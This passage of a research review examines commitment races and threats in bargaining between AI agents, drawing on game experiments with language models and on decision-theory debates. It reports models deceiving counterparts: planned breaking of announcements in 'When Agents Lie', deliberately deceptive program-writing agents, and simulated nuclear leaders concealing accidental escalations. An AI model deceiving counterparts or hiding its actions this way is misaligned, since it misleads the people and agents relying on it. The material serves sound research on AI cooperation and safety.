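The nearest thing to a test of the $10 case comes from a problem in contract economics. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play 1,440 one-off games as buyer and seller. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one buyer. The machine is worth $10,000 to that buyer as it is, $22,000 once adapted, and nothing to anybody else. (In half of the games, all the amounts were three times as large.)

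In 864 of the games, the buyer could name a price after the seller had decided whether to adapt. No seller adapted, which left an ultimatum over $10,000. The buyers offered nothing or the smallest positive amount in all but two games, and the sellers accepted every time. When the sums at stake are small, people reject offers this low about half the time or more.

These sellers yield, which makes them close to ideal counterparts for an early committer. However, the researchers had told each agent to maximise its own side's profit, which is close to telling it to be a narrow consequentialist. A further experiment dropped that instruction in half of its 1,152 games, but the buyers still offered almost nothing and the sellers' decisions about adapting didn't change. The sellers also had no way to show the buyer in advance that they would refuse a low offer, so a policy of refusing would have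 been hard to notice.

The contracts in the study differed in how firmly they bound the buyer. Yao and colleagues compare the results with an experiment on people that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011:

| What the buyer can do after the seller's decision | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | Model pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Name any price | 41.5% | 0% |
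| Buy at $15,000, or name another price | 67.2% | 0% |
| Buy at $15,000, or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Has to buy at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |

(In the last row, the model buyers refused to sign, since they foresaw that the seller wouldn't bother to adapt.)

People gave some weight to an agreed price even when the buyer was free to abandon it. The models gave it none, but they relied completely on a clause the buyer couldn't escape. If other models behave like this, a half-binding commitment will have less force among AI systems than among people, and a fully binding one will have more. The models didn't have to check the clause, though, because the rules of the game guaranteed it.

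Economics textbooks discuss this problem, so the models might have remembered the answer. Yao and colleagues therefore changed the numbers so that the usual advice was wrong. In some games the agreed price was below what the machine was worth without adaptation, so the buyer would buy it anyway and adapting only wasted money. None of the 48 sellers who faced this choice adapted. In other games adapting would win the sale but lose money, but only nine of these reached the decision, so they provide much weaker evidence. The models were probably working from the payoffs they were given, at least when deciding whether to adapt.

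Less capable models were less greedy, apparently by mistake. In a separate game, an agent invested in a product and then offered a price to a program that accepted anything above a tiny minimum. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always offered the minimum. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna forfeited on average about $89,000 of the $137,000 it could have made, mostly by offering far too much, and Claude Haiku 5.5 forfeited about $32,000. When the researchers explained how the program would respond, the losses fell to about $37,000 and $5,000. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kitadai and others, in which prompting models to reason harder about the ultimatum game moved them towards the theoretical solution and away from human behaviour. Both results suggest that models give up less as they get better at working out what a counterpart will accept.

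The money was imaginary, and a model given a list of payoffs may well recognise that it is being tested. Human responders became more willing to accept small shares as the stakes rose. Nobody has shown whether models would do the same, and these sellers had no room to become more accepting.

### Threats between simulated nuclear powers

Models behave very differently when the story is about war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders chose at the same time. Each announced what it meant to do and then picked one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

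Payne counted 285 threats between models, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. If a binding demand for $8 worked 27% of the time, it would bring $2.16 on average, far below the $5 from a fair split. But the 27% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they hadn't been threatened. If they did so on a quarter of those turns, the threats had almost no effect.

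Eight of the 30 actions involved conceding something, and no model ever chose one of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne's models look like refusers, whereas Yao and colleagues' sellers gave in every time. Payne used different and older models, which may explain part of the difference, but I suspect the instructions matter more. In one scenario, the leaders read that allies would reconsider their commitments if they backed down, and in another that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The sellers read no such warnings, and refusing would only have lost them money. In both cases, the models did roughly what the description of their situation made attractive. If that is right, it may be more useful to ask what operators tell models is at stake than whether models yield or refuse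 by nature.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it kept signalling restraint and acting on it. Its opponents learned that they could push it, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, sometimes by suddenly escalating against an opponent that expected it to hold back. This reverses the chain-store pattern, in which toughness fades near the end. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other features.

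None of the announcements was binding. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 acted as they had announced in nearly three quarters of cases, and Gemini did so in half. Being believed didn't make things safer. When Claude Sonnet 4 played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also believed each other but never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. There was only one game of each kind, but they suggest that what matters is what the other side believes you will do. The designated aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which is too close to half to show that going first helped.

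In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one at least once, as if by accident. Only the affected model knew about the accident, and no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, much as a refuser might mistake an honest error for attempted extortion.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested announcements more directly. Three leading models played six games over ten rounds, writing a private plan, making a public announcement and then acting. When the models broke their word, they had mostly planned to do so, and where deception was most common, over 90% of cases were planned. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the resulting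 differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

In the $10 case, the same misunderstanding could lead Bob to accept $2 because his model treats Alice's announcement as binding when it isn't. If his model instead treats announcements as mere talk and Alice really has bound herself, they both get nothing. An agent's experience with one company's models could therefore mislead it about another's.

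### Programs that read each other

In some experiments, the agents write programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code. These experiments come closest to the transparent agents Parfit and Yudkowsky had in mind. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used the language model Kimi K2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, with ten runs for each pairing. In every run, the agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous program and how it had played.

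Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents lost out to the other two kinds, but only moderately, because they put a lot of effort into blocking exploitation. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and relied much more on past behaviour afterwards. In a simulated population where every player could read the others' code, the agents who simply maximised their score took over in the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma.

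Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models can predict what a program will do. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to say which would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time after the researchers had disguised the programs' names. (The models in this test are now more than a year old.)

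Suppose half of a population yields, half always refuses unfair demands, and Alice can tell which is which 88% of the time by reading their code. If she demands $8 only from those she takes for yielders, she averages $6.02, compared with $4 if she had to demand $8 from everyone. But the refusers average $4.40 and the yielders only $2.36. Reading code therefore makes coercion more profitable when some of the population yields, but it also rewards refusing, which is consistent with the first objection.

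The models in the test were noticeably worse at predicting programs with a random element, so Yudkowsky's rule, which has one, would be harder to predict than a flat refusal. A program of a few dozen lines is also far easier to understand than the model that wrote it.

### What models assume about each other

Some evidence supports Kokotajlo's fear that AI systems might turn out to be narrow consequentialists. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length before answering. They note that other recent work found that stronger reasoners cooperate less. *CoopEval* also reports that contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play can restore cooperation, which fits the fourth and fifth objections.

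In a twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against a copy of itself, and causal decision theory tells it to defect because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a first experiment in which training Kimi K2.6 on such games made it more sympathetic to this theory, even in abstract discussion. An agent that reasons this way has less reason to worry that others will copy its decision to commit early.

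By contrast, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports that models do respond to similarity. They cooperated with a copy of themselves because they inferred that its choices matched theirs, and cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices matched. Such agents might not demand $8, since a similar counterpart might demand it too. But telling models to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions, so a developer's wording could determine whether the effect helps.

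Counting on others to reason the same way can also go wrong. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) deals with agents that influence each other without communicating. A comment on related experiments with GPT-5 warns that a model that cooperates because it expects others to think as it does may be exploited by models that reason differently.

### Deflecting a threat

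For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the user. In one, a firm will spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers then adjusted the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour, so how often the models gave in after that is weak evidence of how they would behave by default.

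To make threats less harmful, Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that exists only to attract threats. For instance, the agent might want to stop Alice from burning $100 of her own money as much as it wants to stop her from spending $100 to harm Bob. Alice can then threaten to burn the money and expect the agent to give in as often as it would to a threat against Bob. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

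Under Yudkowsky's rule, if each side loses $10 in a clash, Bob accepts Alice's demand for $8 about 83% of the time and averages roughly nothing. If a surrogate goal removed his loss from clashes, he would average about $1.67 under the same rule. Alice would be no worse off, so she would have no reason to object.

Simply describing the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and responded to that threat in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method also did the least damage to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

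Surrogate goals make commitment races less harmful but not less likely. They also work only if Alice believes that Bob's agent really cares about the burned money, and even then she gains nothing by threatening to burn money instead of making the original, harmful threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat. This would give Alice a reason to switch, but it would make a harmful clash more likely if she failed to notice the surrogate goal.

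## The facts on which the two sides part

Both sides accept the arithmetic of the $10 case, but they disagree about what advanced agents will believe, want and be able to see. Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, though hardly anyone has tried to collect it.

### Whether advanced agents will agree on what is fair

Yudkowsky expects capable agents to adopt policies that give nobody a reason to outthink the other side. Soto replied that a rule against rewarding extra sophistication is already an idea of fairness, one level up from the idea that $5 each is fair. He asked what process would select for that rule.

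*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also finds no strong reason to expect that AI systems will converge on ways of bargaining similar enough to make their demands compatible. DiGiovanni argues that a fair policy would work as reliably as Yudkowsky thinks only if Alice's decision to demand more than half implied that Bob decides the same. He doesn't see why their histories would have linked them that tightly. Another critic pointed out that well-informed people still disagree about what counts as doing well in the standard thought experiments of decision theory.

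How often bargains fail depends on how far agents agree about what is fair. In the case where Bob has no use for more than $5, the Nash solution gives each side $5 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $6.67. Suppose 90% of agents think the Nash solution fair and 10% prefer the other, regardless of which side they are on. If everyone holds out for what they think fair, Alice and Bob clash only when she claims $6.67 and he claims $5, which happens in 9% of bargains. Under Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, with Alice proposing, about 2% fail. But if each agent favours whichever solution gives it more, their claims conflict every time.

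Researchers could test Yudkowsky's expectation by asking models from several developers to name a fair division, once before they know which side they are on and once after. If each model's answer stays the same and the models mostly agree, his expectation becomes much more plausible.

Soto has said he would think eventual coordination much more likely if he became convinced that "trapped priors" were not a problem. These are starting beliefs that stop an agent from acting on the evidence that would correct them. Suppose Alice believes that 90% of counterparts yield, when only 50% do. Watching 20 bargains would almost certainly expose the mistake. She would see about ten counterparts yield, and if 90% really yielded, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be less than 1 in 100,000. She would go on demanding $8 only if she had decided not to let her demands depend on what she sees.

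Yudkowsky doesn't recognise this as updatelessness. He says a rational agent never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent accepts a loss to itself in order to punish it for learning. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn, but he sees a difficulty: its earlier self has to choose which later actions may respond to what it learns, and agents with different starting beliefs will choose differently.

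An experimenter could give copies of one model different beliefs about how often others yield. Before bargaining, each copy would decide whether to let its demand depend on the record of past bargains. If nearly all of them do, Soto's worry is less serious.

### What kind of agents the first AI systems will be

Kokotajlo later called narrow consequentialism "a repulsor state", because agents that understand commitment races have reason to leave it. He also thinks an agent has a strong incentive to bully only if it expects to meet other narrow consequentialists. If it expects counterparts with defences against exploitation, bullying wastes resources, starts fights and may lead the others to gang up on it in advance. AI systems could also learn from history, since some cultures had binding oaths and many developed ideas of fairness that people with different interests could share.

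On balance he expects AI systems to bargain better than people do and to build a society at least as cooperative as the one in Yudkowsky's fiction. He still treats the problem as one of his top priorities.

However, we can know that agents will stop being narrow consequentialists without knowing what they will become. By the earlier calculations, an agent gains by binding itself to demand $8 if it believes that 70% of counterparts yield. An agent does better by adopting Yudkowsky's rule if it expects others to make demands of it and thinks more than 20% of them would notice its policy. The same insight therefore leads to opposite policies, depending on what the agent believed when it had it.

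Current models give some support to Kokotajlo's original fear. As the last section described, they tend to defect in one-off dilemmas, and Yao and colleagues' sellers accepted offers of almost nothing when the researchers told them to maximise profit. But those sellers couldn't show buyers a policy. In a better test, a model told to maximise profit could write an instruction that binds its successor, and the buyer would read it before making an offer. If most models wrote an instruction to refuse low offers, that would be good evidence for Kokotajlo's later view.

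Wei Dai doubts that AI systems will be better than people at handling threats if they learn from people or defer to them. He notes that many people give in to empty threats, such as the threat of hell, that film heroes often give in to threats, and that governments often negotiate with terrorists. Threats from advanced AI may also be unlike anything in human history, so people may handle them even worse than familiar ones. He can imagine a top tier of superintelligences, built by unusually wise or lucky civilisations, that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else.

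Kokotajlo agreed that an AI system that defers to people will be about as good at this as those people are, though one that learns from them could surpass them. If AI causes a really nasty conflict, he thinks there is a good chance, possibly more than even, that deference to people will be the reason. He says another large share of the risk comes from people building naive consequentialists, knowingly or not.

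The ultimatum experiments suggest that Dai has a point. People turn down $2 of $10 fairly often but rarely turn down the same share of a very large sum, so a system that copied them would give in when the stakes were highest. Researchers could test this by offering models trained on human negotiations the same percentage split at rising stakes. A reader of Kokotajlo's post gave a less formal example of human failure. He knew of groups of people who tried to be rational, and even drew on theoretical research about rational agents, but ended up punishing each other because they followed slightly different principles.

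### Whether fair policies have an edge over aggressive ones

DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo both think that some asymmetries favour fairness over aggression. Neither is confident that these asymmetries are strong enough to dissolve the problem, and Kokotajlo says he would stop prioritising it if he were.

In the $10 case, suppose Alice must insist on either $5 or $8. Either way, she gets nothing from counterparts who insist on $8, so her choice matters only with the others. All of these others will give her $5, but only those who yield will give her $8. Insisting on $5 is therefore better unless more than 62.5% of these others yield, however many counterparts insist on $8. If each side loses $10 in a clash, the threshold rises to 83%.

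But aggressive agents also give everyone a reason to yield. If 20% of the population insists on $8, someone who insists on $5 averages $4, while someone who yields averages $4.40. If clashes cost each side $10, the advantage of yielding grows from 40 cents to $2.40. So insisting on a fair split usually beats aggression, yielding beats insisting on a fair split unless refusing deters enough demands, and aggression becomes profitable again once enough agents yield.

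A theorem could show whether this cycle stops. It would have to cover agents that learn from experience, sometimes make mistakes and can sometimes read each other's policies, and show that at least 37.5% of the agents who don't demand $8 keep insisting on $5. Ellingsen's model comes close, but when Dawid and Dermietzel added a little persistent noise, the equal split became unstable.

Tournaments between AI agents would be an easier way to find out. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents the CoopEval benchmark as the start of a research programme for comparing ways of sustaining cooperation. Adding a stage to the benchmark in which agents could bind themselves would show which policies survive.

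### How many agents carry out threats that gain them nothing

An agent gains nothing by insisting on $8 when it knows the other side will refuse, which is why Yudkowsky compares such agents to idiots. DiGiovanni answers that the agent may be following a commitment that looked profitable when it was made. He expects this only of agents with extreme values and little to lose, but adds that nobody knows what misaligned AI systems might prefer.

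Alice has little to lose if, for example, she needs $8 for a project and has so little use for a smaller sum that $5 is worth only $1 to her. Demanding $8 then breaks even if 12.5% of counterparts yield, so it would be rational for her even in a population where six out of seven refuse.

Kokotajlo accepts that if there are enough agents like this, resisting exploitation could cost a narrow consequentialist more than it is worth. (He adds that some agents might value justice for its own sake, and resist anyway.)

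No published experiment seems to have measured what share of agents make unfair demands even when they know their counterpart will refuse. An experimenter could show 100 agents a counterpart's program that always yields, and another 100 a program that refuses unfair demands. If 80 agents in the first group demand an unfair $8 and 40 in the second do, about half of the agents that would exploit a yielding counterpart would make the same demand of one that refuses.

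By the earlier thresholds, Yudkowsky's rule would still beat yielding at that level. If each side loses $10 in a clash, a policy of never accepting would not, because it beats yielding only up to 20%. With 100 agents in each group, the estimate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, which is easily enough to rule out 20%.

The result would depend on the goals the experimenters gave the agents, so the experimenters would have to include some agents with goals like Alice's project. Even then, the experiment would not show how many future AI systems will have such goals.

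### Whether any general decision theory handles these cases

Dai has worked on this problem on and off since 2009 and says others who tried got stuck at roughly the same place. He therefore considers commitment races a fundamental challenge to decision theory, not just a matter of getting AI systems to follow an answer that researchers roughly know. Despite his remark about idiots, Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need rather than offering one.

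Part of the difficulty appears even in a bargain over $10. If Bob refuses often enough to make demanding $8 unprofitable, he gets less than he would by yielding when he meets someone who demands $8 no matter what he does. So no policy can both remove the reward for greed and be the best reply to every demander. A general theory has to include a way to balance these two goals, and the right balance depends on whom the agent expects to meet. A useful theorem would limit how much an unexploitable policy can lose in more complicated bargains, or prove that no such limit exists.

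In one of the partial solutions people have suggested, Alice treats her choice of decision theory as a move in the game. She picks a theory that gives Bob his best payoff if his theory plainly has him do his part in the arrangement she considers best for both. Bob then has no reason to pick a more aggressive theory. But Alice has to know which arrangement is best for both, and Bob may have a different one in mind.

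Another suggestion is that an agent should accept whatever it works out by thinking, but treat what it observes as an updateless agent would. Such an agent would never have a reason to think less, which removes one cause of haste. But if Bob follows this rule and works out by thought alone that Alice will insist on $8, he gives it to her. Soto objected that other agents may exploit this, and that thinking and observing may not be sharply distinct.

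Kokotajlo suspects that no simple algorithm of the usual kind does well among many different agents that learn about each other and make binding commitments. He thinks most people might outperform the best such algorithm, and he suggests comparing formal theories with a wise, virtuous person who has plenty of time and good tools. Dai prefers to study how people become less confused about such questions, so that an AI system could do the same. He admits that if decision theory has no simple solution, this project probably doesn't have one either. A tournament open to both people and formal rules would at least show whether Kokotajlo's guess is right.

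### Making a clash less costly

The parties don't have to settle any of this to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for players who send representatives to play for them. For example, two sides might make the same demands as before but agree that, if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, so that the likely winner stays the same but nobody dies. The surrogate goals in the last section are another example, and single combat between champions is a possible historical one.

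Such agreements can backfire if they make the parties bolder. When each side loses $10 in a clash, the population in the opening section stops racing once 20% commit early, and the average payoff is $4.40. Suppose an agreement reduces that loss to zero. If nobody changes their demands, the average rises to $4.80. If everyone chooses again, knowing that a clash now costs them nothing, 60% commit early and the average falls to $3.20. The parties gain only if they keep bargaining as though a clash still cost them $10.

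DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, worked out when each party would want such an agreement for selfish reasons. In their model, each party submits a program that can read the other's, and chooses whichever program looks best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. A renegotiating program acts as it otherwise would, but if this leads to a clash, it checks whether both programs would accept some better outcome and, if so, takes it. If a party is certain that others won't punish it for renegotiating, it never expects to do worse by adding this step.

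The parties might still disagree about which better outcome to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's announcement. Suppose Alice insists on $8, Bob insists on $5, and a clash would cost each of them $10. Alice can safely offer to accept any outcome that gives Bob $0 and her $0 or more. Bob could have got $0 by conceding everything, so the offer gives him no reason to hold out. Bob makes the matching offer. The two sets overlap only where both get $0, so they end up with that instead of losing $10 each.

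In general, renegotiation gives each party at least the worst payoff it could have in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. When two parties divide $10, that worst payoff is zero, so the guarantee is worth $10 to each side if a clash costs each of them $10, and nothing if a clash already leaves them with zero. In another example, the guarantee helps even though a clash leaves both sides with zero. Two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting, and each wants a different slot, worth 3 to the side that prefers it and 1 to the other. If they insist on different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both get 0. With renegotiation, each gets at least 1, for instance by meeting at a third time that neither likes much.

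More rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a better outcome, because each side may believe that the other is about to give it nearly everything it wants, and so improve its own offer only slightly each time.

According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a less technical account, the result requires the parties to commit independently. Everyone must know the payoffs, the available strategies, and that every commitment is credible. Their beliefs must also meet some mild conditions, such as the one about punishment. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study commitments that others can verify afterwards. In some settings a fast method can determine whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but in others no fast method is known.

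A commitment race violates the first requirement, since one side may bind itself and announce this before the other has chosen. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument survives, but says it needs more careful checking. If it doesn't survive, a party that commits second might lose the chance of an agreement, so the remedy for commitment races would itself give parties a reason to race.

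The condition about punishment is also uncertain. A counterpart might bargain harder against Bob merely because he uses such agreements. One of the 2024 programs offers its fallback to anybody who renegotiates, however aggressively, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni expects this to be easy to fix but has not confirmed it.

Bob also needs to know that his taking part won't lead Alice to demand more. This could mean that she doesn't raise her demand in response to his decision, or that she doesn't demand more because she expects him to take part. If she demands 60% whether or not he takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had she known from the start that he wouldn't, she meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether Bob should object in that case. Checking either condition means finding out what Alice would have done in a situation that never happened.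 Surrogate goals might avoid this, because Bob may only have to verify that she changed her goals before setting her demands.

Finally, developers might rule out these agreements by accident. A strict rule that an AI system must never change its goals without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no one to give approval. The agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments of this kind. It reports that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

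### What would settle each question

| Question | Decisive observation or proof | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Will advanced agents share an idea of fairness? | Models from different developers name the same division before and after learning which side they are on | No direct test; informed people still disagree about decision theory |
| Will early AI systems be narrow consequentialists? | Profit-maximising models that can bind their successors still choose to accept low offers | Recent models defect in one-off dilemmas and accept almost nothing when told to maximise profit |
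| Do fair policies have an edge? | A proof, or a long tournament, in which at least 37.5% of non-aggressive agents keep insisting on half | Ellingsen's model favours equal splits; Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations show them breaking down |
| How many agents make demands that gain them nothing? | The rate of demands for $8 against a visible refuser, compared with a visible yielder | No direct measurement |
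| Is there a general decision theory for these cases? | A rule for complex bargains with a proved limit on its losses, or a proof that none exists | Yudkowsky's rule handles $10; he and Dai both say they lack a general solution |
| Do safe Pareto improvements survive when one side moves first? | A proof of the 2024 result without independent commitments | Unpublished work suggests that they do |
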